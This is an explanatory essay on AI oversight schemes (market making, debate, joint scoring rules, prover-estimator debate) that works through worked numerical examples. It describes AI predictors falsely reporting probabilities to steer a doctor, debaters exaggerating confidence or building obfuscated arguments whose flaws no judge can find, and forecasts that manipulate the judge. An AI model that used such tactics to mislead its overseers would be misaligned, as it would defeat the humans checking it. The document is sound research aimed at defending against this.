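The induction describes a predictor that has finished learning. Early in training, the predictor might answer 14 instead of 12 for the sum of 7 and 5, which are part of a longer list. The adversary can then quote 14 and 13 as the sums of the list's two parts. The judge correctly adds them to get 27, and training pushes the predictor towards 27 as the sum of the whole list. Shah's worry was that the judge would treat garbage as correct because he couldn't check it.

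Another commenter pointed out that longer chains make this worse. Splitting a list of 1,024 numbers down to single numbers produces 2,047 questions. If the predictor is independently wrong on one question in a thousand and every error carries through to the total, the total is right only about 13 per cent of the time. The commenter wanted a proof that training rewards correct answers even when the predictor is sometimes wrong. Hubinger replied that his argument doesn't assume a correct predictor, and that it does prove this in the limit of unlimited training data.

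There is some reason to expect training to correct errors on the simplest questions first, because the judge can check single numbers directly. Answers about pairs can then build on correct answers about single numbers, and so on for longer lists. A third commenter expected correctness to "creep up" in this way if the judge knows that a half-trained predictor is more reliable on simpler questions. If one argument relied on a wrong answer, the adversary could reply in the next round by quoting the predictor's answer to a simpler question. For instance, it could say that the last number is 12 and that the predictor gives 143 for the rest, so the total is 155.

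For this to happen, the predictor has to train on the small questions as well as the large ones. Hubinger suggested that when an argument quotes an answer, the developers should sometimes run the whole game on the quoted question too. Running it on every question would take 2,047 games for the long list. Following one randomly chosen half at each split would take only 11, but reach any particular number only once in 1,024 attempts. In debate, an opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judge straight to it. Hubinger mentioned choosing questions by how useful the extra training would be, which might recover some of that advantage.

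### Answers that support each other

Working from the bottom up requires some answer that can be defended without quoting another. Shah imagined a predictor that answers 2 to "What is 8 − 5?" and 8 to "What is 2 + 5?" The adversary can defend the first answer by quoting the second, and the second by quoting the first. Each step is valid algebra, but both answers are wrong. Anyone would notice the errors with numbers this small, but Shah meant the example to stand for equations so long that the judge can check the rearrangement but not the arithmetic.

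If these are the only arguments the judge hears, the predictor forecasts both verdicts perfectly, and more training would not correct it.

Hubinger thought the judge could in principle prevent this for any question a computer can answer, by accepting only quotations that lead to smaller questions and eventually to something he can check. Shah replied that no real judge would manage it, and compared the claim to saying that a person could in theory write down a reward that captures everything they want.

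They disagreed less about how often circles would matter. Shah accepted that the truth usually has many arguments in its favour, and that they would rarely all fail in the same way. In his example, the adversary could quote the predictor's answer to "What is 3 + 5?" If that answer is 8, the judge has an argument for 3 as well as one for 2. Both wanted to see experiments.

Amplification has the same weakness. In another of Shah's examples, one person is asked for 100 + 100 and passes on the question "What is 2 × 100?", which the next person turns back into 100 + 100. Eventually someone runs out of helpers and guesses 150. Adding more people to the chain doesn't help if they all rewrite the question the same way. Debate is partly protected because the judge sees the whole path and an opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

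### Questions with no smaller version

Half a list is easier to add up than the whole list, but it is much harder to identify a smaller version of the patient's question about his knee. The adversary might quote the predictor on whether worn cartilage causes most of his pain. That question could be as hard to settle as whether to operate, and its answer might depend on how well he would respond to surgery, which is part of the original question.

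This problem also affects Hubinger's suggestion for dealing with misleading arguments, which is to let the adversary quote the predictor's answer to "Should H be convinced by argument X?" If the answer is no, the judge can ignore X without reading a long refutation. But deciding whether an argument about surgery should convince someone is no simpler than deciding about the surgery. Shah was willing to rely on smaller questions for simple algorithmic problems, and the commenter who expected correctness to increase gradually agreed that the idea was less natural for other problems.

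The proofs also assume optimal models. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that physical machines can't in practice solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models the proofs describe. Arguments that these schemes are safe at equilibrium therefore wouldn't show that any real system is safe. Hubinger agreed with the gist, but thought it only meant that researchers also need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. He regards the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful each scheme is in theory.

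The judge in the proofs is idealised too. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the problem, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Sorting a list is in P, but no person can sort a list of a trillion names. People can also solve small cases of problems that are thought to lie outside P.

### Forecasts that come true because the judge sees them

The predictor should forecast what the judge would think if he never saw the forecast, but the judge sees it when an argument quotes it.

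Suppose the patient would finish at 0.3 in favour of the operation if nobody quoted a forecast. The adversary may tell him the predictor's forecast, p, and he takes a high number as a sign that the operation must be right. His final verdict, R(p), is

- 0.3 if p is 0.4 or less;
- 0.3 + 3(p − 0.4) if p is between 0.4 and 0.6;
- 0.9 if p is 0.6 or more.

A forecast p is self-fulfilling if R(p) = p. The self-fulfilling forecasts here are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.9. Each is exactly right if the patient hears it, although he would have finished at 0.3 if he had heard no forecast.

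Suppose the developers keep retraining the predictor on the latest verdict. If its first forecast is 0.42, the patient finishes at 0.36. The next forecast is then 0.36, he finishes at 0.3, and the forecast stays at 0.3. If the first forecast is 0.50, the next two are 0.60 and 0.90. A difference of 0.08 in the first forecast therefore reverses the advice. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), by Oesterheld and colleagues, makes the general point that with this kind of training, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which self-fulfilling forecast the predictor reaches.

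A predictor that accounted for its own influence would choose 0.9 over 0.3. Its average log loss would be 0.33 rather than 0.61, because the patient's outcome would be closer to certain and so easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, adds that such a predictor may choose a forecast that is close to a self-fulfilling one, but not exactly equal to it, if this makes the world easier to predict.

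The problem is older than AI. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction can still come true if people react to it. They and Herbert Simon found that at least one self-fulfilling forecast exists if R is continuous (has no jumps). This is because an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal.

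When R does jump, there may be no such forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. A forecast of 90 per cent is wrong because the patient then gets the care, and a forecast of 20 per cent is wrong because the patient does not. The forecast that scores best is exactly 70 per cent, the highest that leaves the patient without the care.

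The judge's rule for adding numbers avoids these problems because every quoted answer concerns a shorter list, whose total doesn't depend on the verdict about the longer one. Shah's circular pair is a self-fulfilling forecast spread over two questions. Hubinger recognised that without smaller questions, amplification can have several stable outcomes, and that whatever selects among them could have great power over the result.

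### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy begins with conditional forecasts. The hospital asks for the risk of death with and without extra care, then chooses the treatment. Each forecast is for a specified treatment, so it can no longer change the risk by changing the treatment.

But a single predictor can still raise its score by steering the choice. Suppose treatment A works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time. If the predictor reports both rates accurately, the doctor chooses A and the predictor's average log score is −0.69. If it falsely reports that A works only one time in five, the doctor chooses B. Its forecast for B is still accurate, and B's outcome is easier to predict because B usually fails, so its average score rises to −0.56.

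Hudson uses at least two predictors and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. The doctor takes the more favourable forecast for each treatment and picks the better treatment. If both predictors lie about A, the doctor picks B and both score zero. If either one tells the truth about A instead, the doctor picks A. The honest predictor then scores −0.69 before the subtraction and the liar −0.92, so the honest one ends up with 0.22. A predictor no longer gains by steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment, since that raises the other predictor's score just as much.

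Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Forecasts for the other actions can be somewhat wrong, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses among acceptable actions at random. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this without treating some outcomes, actions or predictors differently.

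The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. The experiments used small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes, and did not require persuading anyone. Without the joint rule, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the joint rule, accuracy and results both kept rising, and the rule also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

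The conditional forecasts are essential. Suppose the developers instead score two predictors against each other on their plain forecasts for the knee patient and tell him the average. If both forecast 0.3, one can switch to 0.9. The patient then hears 0.6 and finishes at 0.9, and the predictor that switched beats the other by 0.79. If both forecast 0.9, neither can gain by switching. Competition therefore eliminates all of the three self-fulfilling forecasts except the one furthest from what he would have thought on his own.

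Another approach, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is to train a predictor so that the consequences of its forecasts never affect its training. This should remove any reason to prefer 0.9 because it makes the outcome easier to predict. But if the patient will hear the forecast, either 0.3 or 0.9 would still be accurate, and something else has to determine which one the predictor gives.

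For market making, the developers could ask the predictor what the patient would conclude if he heard no forecast, and the predictor should then give 0.3. To score that answer, they could sometimes run the game without showing him a forecast. The developers would have to stop the adversary from quoting forecasts about the patient's verdict, while still letting it quote answers to questions that don't depend on that verdict. Hudson sees a different use for market making and debate alongside joint scoring. Real forecasts may cover far more outcomes than a person can take in, and the arguments could direct the decision-maker's attention to the ones that matter.

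## Debate between two opposing sides

Debate avoids self-fulfilling forecasts because its basic form has no forecast. Two models argue, and the judge's decision settles which of them earns the reward. Irving and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob and set out the game in five steps:

1. Alice and Bob both see the question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
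4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong. Developers need the debates only for training. Afterwards, a user who asks a question gets the answer from step 2.

A debater doesn't have to reply to everything the other side says. If Alice gives the patient four reasons for an operation and her conclusion needs all four, Bob only has to refute one of them. A debate can therefore be short even when the full case on either side would be very long. Debaters also have to stick to their original answers. In the debate over holidays, if Alice responds to Bob's "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

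Reasons that each add a little weight are harder to handle this way. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack a weak reason only if the debater who gave it overstated that confidence. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020) that the reward must then change too. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99 per cent will look better than an honest opponent 98 times in 100. A model that learns to win as often as possible will therefore exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano use a proper scoring rule instead. With log loss, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 higher than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, so the honest debater scores about 0.09 higher on average. The game stays zero-sum if each debater's reward is the difference between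 the two scores.

### Where a forecast can enter

People are too slow and expensive to judge millions of training debates. Irving and colleagues propose training another model on human decisions and having it judge most of the debates. This model can be less capable than the debaters if judging is easier than debating. Developers can check it by showing the same debates to people. It reads a finished debate, whereas the predictor in market making has to forecast the verdict before seeing the arguments.

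*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) suggests a forecast closer to market making, in which a model estimates the final outcome after every turn so that debaters get feedback on each statement. Suppose the estimate for the operation rises from 0.30 to 0.55 when Alice speaks and falls to 0.35 when Bob replies. If each change counts for one side and against the other, Alice's total is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, which is the last estimate minus the first. Splitting her case into smaller pieces would not raise her total, so she doesn't have to be myopic. A market-making adversary would have scored 0.45 in the same exchange, because it is rewarded for movement in both directions.

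### Why the game always has a value

Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and earns v, the judge's final probability of "yes", while Bob argues for "no" and earns 1 − v. If they take turns and both see everything said so far, we can find the best play by working backwards. If Alice speaks last, she picks the statement that makes v highest, and if Bob does, he picks the one that makes it lowest. The speaker before that can predict the reply to each possible statement and picks the one with the best result for them, and so on back to the opening statement. With finitely many possible statements, such a debate therefore always has an equilibrium in which neither debater randomises.

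A debater loses nothing by being predictable. Alice wants v to be high even if Bob foresaw every word of her argument. But the market-making adversary earns a reward only when the forecast moves, so it has to make arguments the predictor did not expect.

Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters speak at the same time to remove any advantage from the speaking order, but each debater may then have to guess what the other will say. Suppose Alice can open with the recovery story or with the scan, and Bob must prepare a reply to one of them without knowing which she will choose. The patient ends at 0.4 if Bob guesses right and at 0.8 if he doesn't. Alice can guarantee an average of 0.6 by tossing a coin to choose, and Bob can hold her to 0.6 by doing the same. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two averages always match in a finite zero-sum game if the players may randomise, and the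 matching figure is called the value of the game.

Every equilibrium gives the same value. Suppose one equilibrium gave Alice 0.6 on average and another gave her 0.7. If she plays her strategy from the second against Bob's from the first, she can't get more than 0.6, because her first strategy was a best response to Bob's. But she can't get less than 0.7, because Bob's second strategy was a best response to the one she is playing. Both can't be true, so the two values must be equal.

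Randomising therefore doesn't undo debate's equilibrium, although the patient in this example still finishes at 0.4 or 0.8, not 0.6. Training also has to reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that has started lying again. Training against a pool of older debaters sometimes prevents this.

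### One judge, several games

The value depends on how the judge reacts to arguments. For the judge described earlier, argument A can lead to a final verdict of 0.2 or 0.8, while argument B leads to 0.9 whatever comes next. The game allows two arguments in total.

| Who chooses the arguments | Average final verdict |
|---|---|
| Alice ("yes"), then Bob ("no") | 0.9 |
| Bob, then Alice | 0.8 |
| A market-making adversary | 0.7 |
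| A lone persuader for "yes" | 0.9 |
| A lone persuader for "no" | 0.2 |

If Alice speaks first, she chooses B and gets a verdict of 0.9. If Bob speaks first, he prefers A, because Alice can then raise the verdict only to 0.8. The lone persuader for "no" uses A and then lowers the verdict to 0.2. The market-making adversary gets its 0.7 by mixing the arguments at random.

In this tree, an opponent protects the judge from reaching the verdict of 0.2. But every figure in the table comes from the judge's reactions and would be the same if the right answer were 0.3. The protection also ends when the debate does. If Bob opens with A, one more argument can move the judge to either 0.2 or 0.8, so someone who speaks to the judge alone after A could still lead him to 0.2.

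### Two positions or all of them

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger prefers market making to debate partly because it isn't limited to two positions. However, debaters can choose their two positions from a wider set. If Alice proposes surgery and an injection would beat it, Bob can propose the injection and win. If the judge can rank any two treatments, Alice can avoid losing this way only by opening with the one the judge would rank highest. For this reason, Michael and colleagues think the difference may be minor. They expect debaters that choose their own answers to end up with the same answer as market making.

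For debate to select the best answer reliably, the judge's rankings must be consistent. Suppose that after a debate the judge prefers surgery to exercise, exercise to an injection, and an injection to surgery. If the two debaters answer at the same time, the equilibrium is for each to pick one of the three treatments at random. Each debater then has an even chance of winning, but the user gets an arbitrary treatment.

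Hubinger's comparison also assumes that market making reaches its stable state. With a persuadable judge, the adversary keeps choosing between extremes at random, and some positions may never come up in a given run. Market making has an advantage, though, when a third option would change how the judge sees the other two. The adversary can raise that option at any point, while a debater who raises it late has to abandon an earlier answer.

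### Settling a huge question with one small check

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE with a judge who can do only quick calculations. With no debate, the judge can answer only what he can work out himself. With one statement, Alice can offer a solution for him to check. With two, she needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. With three, she needs a statement that leaves her a winning answer to every reply Bob could make, and further turns extend this pattern. A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a question of this form, which amounts to asking who wins a game of limited length.

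Their example is counting the primes up to a number such as 10¹⁰⁰. The debaters keep halving the range, as in Shah's debate over a list of numbers, and after about 333 splits the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because Bob then has no false claim to pursue.

The theorem assumes a judge who can settle the last disputed point and who decides the debate on that point alone. Real judges may not meet these conditions. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. The disputed point may also contain terms the judge doesn't know. In a debate about a thousand-page proof, the judge might have to check that one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. Irving and colleagues think a careful amateur could do this,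 but say experiments are needed to find out whether people are good at it.

Questions about chance cause a separate difficulty. Suppose Alice simulates next month's weather one hour at a time. She can choose every gust of wind so that each hour looks plausible but the month ends with a very unlikely hurricane. Bob then has no single bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues did not have a natural protocol for such cases.

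### When the honest side wins

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study what can go wrong in a debate even when the judge never miscalculates. In their model, the world is a list of facts, and each debater makes N statements, each of which truthfully reveals one fact. The judge works out the probabilities from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

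If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate leads to the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more relevant fact, the outcome can be completely wrong. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

Some questions put one side at a disadvantage even when that side is right. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound. All ten are sound, but the judge starts out giving each bolt an independent 50 per cent chance of being cracked. Alice, who argues that the bridge is safe, can make only five statements, so she shows him five sound bolts. Bob, who argues that it is unsafe, talks only about the paint, which is irrelevant. Because five bolts remain unchecked, the judge now puts the chance that the bridge is safe at (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

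This judge has overlooked Bob's silence. If any bolt were cracked, Bob could have won at once by showing it, so his silence is good evidence that they are all sound. The prime-counting debate relies on the same inference, since the judge accepts every total that Bob doesn't challenge. The judge could infer nothing from silence in market making, but he can in debate because he knows what Bob wants. A cautious judge could ignore silence and accept only what a debater has proved, but Michael and colleagues note that this makes the method less powerful.

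On other questions, each new fact can reverse the judge's opinion. For example, suppose every flat in a building has a switch that toggles the hall light, and each resident probably left the switch alone. The judge assumes that the light is off. When he learns that one resident pressed the switch, he becomes confident that it is on, and when he learns of another, he becomes just as confident that it is off. The last speaker wins unless one debater has enough statements to cover all the residents who matter.

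A debater can also use up an opponent's turns with distractions. Suppose Bob mentions a rare complication of exercise, and Alice has to explain that a simple precaution prevents it. If her explanation takes five turns, Bob has wasted all five by using one of his own.

Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate in both orders. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the tree above, the two orders gave 0.9 and 0.8, so whatever the truth is, at least one is off by 0.05 or more. In their setup, the second speaker always does at least as well as the first, while in the tree the first speaker had the advantage because the opening argument limited what could follow. The test doesn't catch everything, though, since the bridge debate gives 3 per cent in either order.

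Debate works best when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the patient starts at even odds on the operation. Two facts in its favour multiply the odds by 6 and by 2, and three facts against it divide them by 3, 2 and 2. Each debater uses the strongest facts first, so the order of speaking doesn't matter. After two facts each, the odds are 12/6, or two to one in favour. With all five facts, they would be even. The error comes only from the evidence that neither side had time to use. The judge can put an upper limit on this error, because each remaining fact is no stronger than the last one he heard from the same side.

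### Judges who prefer what they already believe

Human judges are less careful than the judge in this example. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. If the patient already believes that exercise wears out cartilage, Alice can open with that claim. Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the patient doesn't.

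Proposed remedies for unreliable judgment include training judges, choosing better ones, avoiding questions that people judge badly, and taking a majority vote. Voting helps only if most judges tend to be right. Three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time. Skilled debaters would also learn to weaken or strengthen the judge's biases, which helps only if weakening a bias is easier than strengthening it.

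*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* adds that when the truth takes longer to explain than a falsehood, the dishonest debater also has more steps to attack. A commenter replied that this is partly as it should be, because long arguments contain more steps that could be wrong. That is true in general, but it doesn't help a debater whose long argument is correct.

### Must every bad argument have an answer?

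In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) asks what would protect a judge who is easy to fool. Demski assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that explains what is wrong with it.

A debater with no honest reply left might try a dishonest one, hoping the debate ends before the other side can answer. Suppose a convincing rebuttal earns 1 point and takes 1 from the other side, and the debate has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each turn. A false rebuttal earns 1 point but has a 90 per cent chance of being rebutted and losing it, for an average gain of 0.1. Demski therefore proposes taking 2 points from a debater whose argument is rebutted. The average then becomes 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the debater does better to concede, which earns 0.

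This game is no longer zero-sum, which Kovařík had warned against in an earlier analysis that Demski discusses. Suppose Bob sees a flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it raises his chance of winning by 5 per cent but has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. Bob should mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, but he may do better to keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose.

Demski's scoring can have a similar effect. If Alice lies and Bob expects her to answer his rebuttal convincingly more than half the time, he should concede, which leaves the lie unchallenged. Rohin Shah made this point in the comments. If every argument has some rebuttal that the judge finds convincing, nothing in the game distinguishes honest from dishonest play, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. If true arguments eventually run out of convincing rebuttals, and the debate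 is long enough to reach that point, the honest side has the last word and ordinary zero-sum scoring is sufficient.

Demski largely accepted this and gave up most of the case for the new scoring, but still hoped that misleading rebuttals of true arguments, even if they always exist, are harder for a model to find in training.

### Paying to look closer

Rebuttals can also repeat without resolving the dispute. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems, and had them go deeper into one disputed claim in each round. At first, they picked at random which debater chose the claim. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could settle.

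Their remedy was to let a debater choose the next claim in exchange for a small loss of score. After each round, both debaters say whether they will accept that loss. The debate ends if neither will, and if both will, one is picked at random to choose.

A comment under *AI safety via market making* explains why the fee should fall mainly on the dishonest side. The judge trusts a disputed claim only if someone has supported it with points the judge can check. With a fee of 0.01, an honest debater whose argument reaches such a point in ten steps pays 0.10 and wins. A debater with a circular argument, such as Shah's pair of false equations, can pay forever without reaching one. The opponent only has to state a different answer and decline to pay.

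### Flaws that nobody can find

The fee doesn't help if an argument does reach points that the judge can check and nearly all of those points are correct. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. He argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, but nobody knows which. He defends each of them in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one error. An opponent who checks ten of them has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the error, and a dishonest debater who has one claim checked at random will almost always pass.

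Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater says it isn't prime, because a reliable test shows that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but knowing which would be a step towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake he can't locate.

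A judge might not be fooled by this example, since factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano had more trouble with physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too. In some that they drew out, less than half of the argument contained about 30 points, and the largest disagreement on any point was between near certainty and 96 per cent. Such small differences matter because 30 independent steps that are each 96 per cent likely have only about a 29 per cent chance of all being correct.

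Bob's silence is therefore evidence for Alice only if he could have found the flaw. The PSPACE theorem guarantees that he could, because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, Barnes and Christiano think, the judge can rely only on arguments short enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to survive a few errors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) argues that this is a severe limit, because a model may reach an answer quickly by reasoning that no person could follow, while the version a person could follow is far longer. If the longer version takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, too many for the model to write out.

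A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is the kind that hides errors. The reply was that an expert may know this only from experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems can sense that one approach will get messy, but can't prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano saw two possible solutions. One is to trust what models have learned from data without arguing each case. The other is to restrict debate to arguments whose flaws the debaters can reliably find, which is the approach used in prover-estimator debate in 2025.

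## Prover-estimator debate and its stability condition

An opponent who has to point out the faulty step loses to an obfuscated argument, because nobody knows which step is faulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give the opponent an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then has to pick out a wrong estimate. She can't do this if neither of them can find the flaw.

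A debate goes through these steps:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A computer draws a yes or a no at random, using Bob's probability. Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or right. She then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers settle it by an agreed rule.
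4. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and which subclaims are likely to fail together.
5. The computer draws an answer to every subclaim from Bob's estimates and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one subclaim as the new current claim, and the procedure returns to step 3.
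7. After a fixed number of splits, Alice says whether Bob's last estimate is too low, too high or right, and the judge answers the remaining subclaim himself.

Let d be the number of splits, and let r be 1/ρ, where ρ measures how fragile an argument Alice may use. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, Alice's rewards are

Opening: rᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer

Split k, counting down from d to 1: rᵏ × s × (result of the rule − Bob's earlier estimate)

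Judge's check: s × (judge's answer − Bob's last estimate)

where s is +1 if Alice says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. When ρ is above 1, the rewards grow from one split to the next, so Bob can't profit from a lie at the start by paying a small penalty for it later.

### A run with sixty studies

Suppose the question is whether exercise works as well as surgery for the patient's kind of knee trouble. The agreed rule is that it does if more than half of 60 published studies are sound and support it. In fact, 40 meet both conditions. There is one split, and ρ is 4.

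If Bob is accurate throughout, Alice earns only the opening reward, which is 1/16, or 0.0625. If Bob instead falsely gives the claim a probability of 0.2, the opening reward falls to 0.0125 on average. But Alice then says his estimate is too low, and he has two ways to continue.

If Bob estimates the studies accurately, the rule gives a yes, and Alice earns ¼ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2 for the inconsistency. Or he can lower his estimates for the studies until the rule gives a yes only 20 per cent of the time. At least ten of the 40 supporting studies have to fail before the majority disappears. If that happens 80 per cent of the time, at least eight studies fail on average, so some study must have an estimate of 0.8 or less. Alice picks that study, the judge finds that it does support the claim, and she earns at least 0.2. Either way she ends up with at least 0.2125, so Bob would have done better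 to be honest.

### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

Now suppose the claim is false and Alice defends it with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives each step a 0.99 probability of being correct.

These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing on average at the split. If she picks a step and says 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She gets no opening reward because she answered yes and the draw was a no. If she had answered no and defended that answer with a stable argument, she would have kept the opening reward.

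Bob may not know whether the main claim is true either, but he only has to make estimates that Alice can't systematically beat. If he assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a thousand claims of which 700 are true, and Alice can't tell which ones, her challenges earn nothing on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob of limited size can always do this. They start with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test that uses Alice's own abilities can tell the estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left, and Bob consists of those adjustments. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because finding each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him some other way.

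### Stability

Stability limits how much small errors in Bob's estimates can change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρδ whenever each estimate is within δ of the correct answer.

In the example with 60 studies, if each estimate is off by δ, at most 40δ of the supporting studies fail on average. At least ten have to fail to change the result, so the probability of a wrong result is at most 40δ/10 = 4δ, and ρ is 4. If every estimate is 0.02 too low, the conclusion is off by at most 0.08.

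A chain of 100 steps that fails if any step fails is much less stable. Bob can lower his estimate for each step from 1 to 0.99, say that exactly one step is wrong, and so lower his estimate for the conclusion from 1 to 0, which makes ρ 100. If the game were set up for a ρ of 4, he could lower his estimate for a correct chain to 0.2 by lowering his estimate for each step by only 0.008. That would cut Alice's opening reward by 0.05, and the judge's check would give her back only 0.008. An honest Alice would then earn less than if Bob were honest, so Bob would have a reason to lie.

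The developers could set ρ to 100 instead, but with one split, this lowers an honest Alice's reward from 1/16 to 1/10,000, which gives a much weaker training signal. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half doesn't help. Each split then has a ρ of only 2, but getting down to single steps takes seven splits, so the combined factor is 2⁷, or 128.

The bound for the studies allows for studies failing together, which the 2025 definition did not. That definition limited the error in each estimate given the answers to the earlier subclaims. With a limit of 0.02, the chance that ten or more of the 40 studies fail is about one in 200 million. But Bob could say that in 8 per cent of cases, ten randomly chosen studies all fail. His estimate for each study, taken alone, would be only 0.02 too low, while the conclusion would be off by 0.08. The corrected definition covers this case because it limits the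 errors in the separate estimates.

### Provability by the prover

Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims. In the paper, 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to her, and a decomposition is 𝒜-provable if one of these strategies correctly answers the main question and every subclaim that can come up, down to the ones the judge checks.

In the knee example, this means Alice can read any of the 60 studies and tell whether it is sound and supports the claim, so she knows which of Bob's estimates is furthest off. The condition fails for RSA-2048 if she splits the question into claims about where its factors lie, because she can't tell which of those claims are true.

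In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving explained why the condition matters. Without it, one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic code redundant enough to make the argument stable. The subclaims would then be about the code, and Alice might not know how to answer them.

### A stable argument and a stable forecast

In prover-estimator debate, ρ depends only on the rule and the correct answers to the subclaims, so one can calculate it without knowing anything about how the judge thinks. In market making, by contrast, whether a forecast is stable depends on how the judge reacts to arguments.

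A patient who has accepted a chain of 100 steps may keep believing its conclusion whatever anyone tells him, even though ρ is 100. One frightening story about a torn ligament may make him give up the conclusion from the 60 studies, even though ρ for that argument is still 4.

The frightening story has no place in the debate because the judge never weighs the whole argument. He only answers a small question at the end, such as whether one study supports the claim. This gives Alice less room to persuade him, but it doesn't make his own opinion about the operation robust to persuasion.

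### What the theorems promise

Write h for 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the reward that an honest Alice gets from an honest Bob. The corrected paper proves two main results:

- Completeness: if Alice has a stable decomposition of a question and can answer its subclaims, she can earn at least h on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average over all questions to at most h × (share she answers correctly) + η.

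Soundness doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable or its subclaims to be ones she can answer. The game may reject a correct answer if she has only an unstable argument for it, but she gains nothing by using an unstable argument for a false answer.

Together, the two results limit how often Alice can be wrong once training has settled. Suppose she answers a share w of the questions wrongly. The limit on w has four parts:

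- Some questions may lack a suitable decomposition. The proof allows them to cost an honest Alice up to 2εh on average, so she can still earn h − 2εh.
- The soundness error η is εh, so a good Bob holds the actual Alice to (1 − w)h + εh.
- The actual Bob may fall short of the best response by up to εh.
- Alice may fall short of her own best strategy by up to εh.

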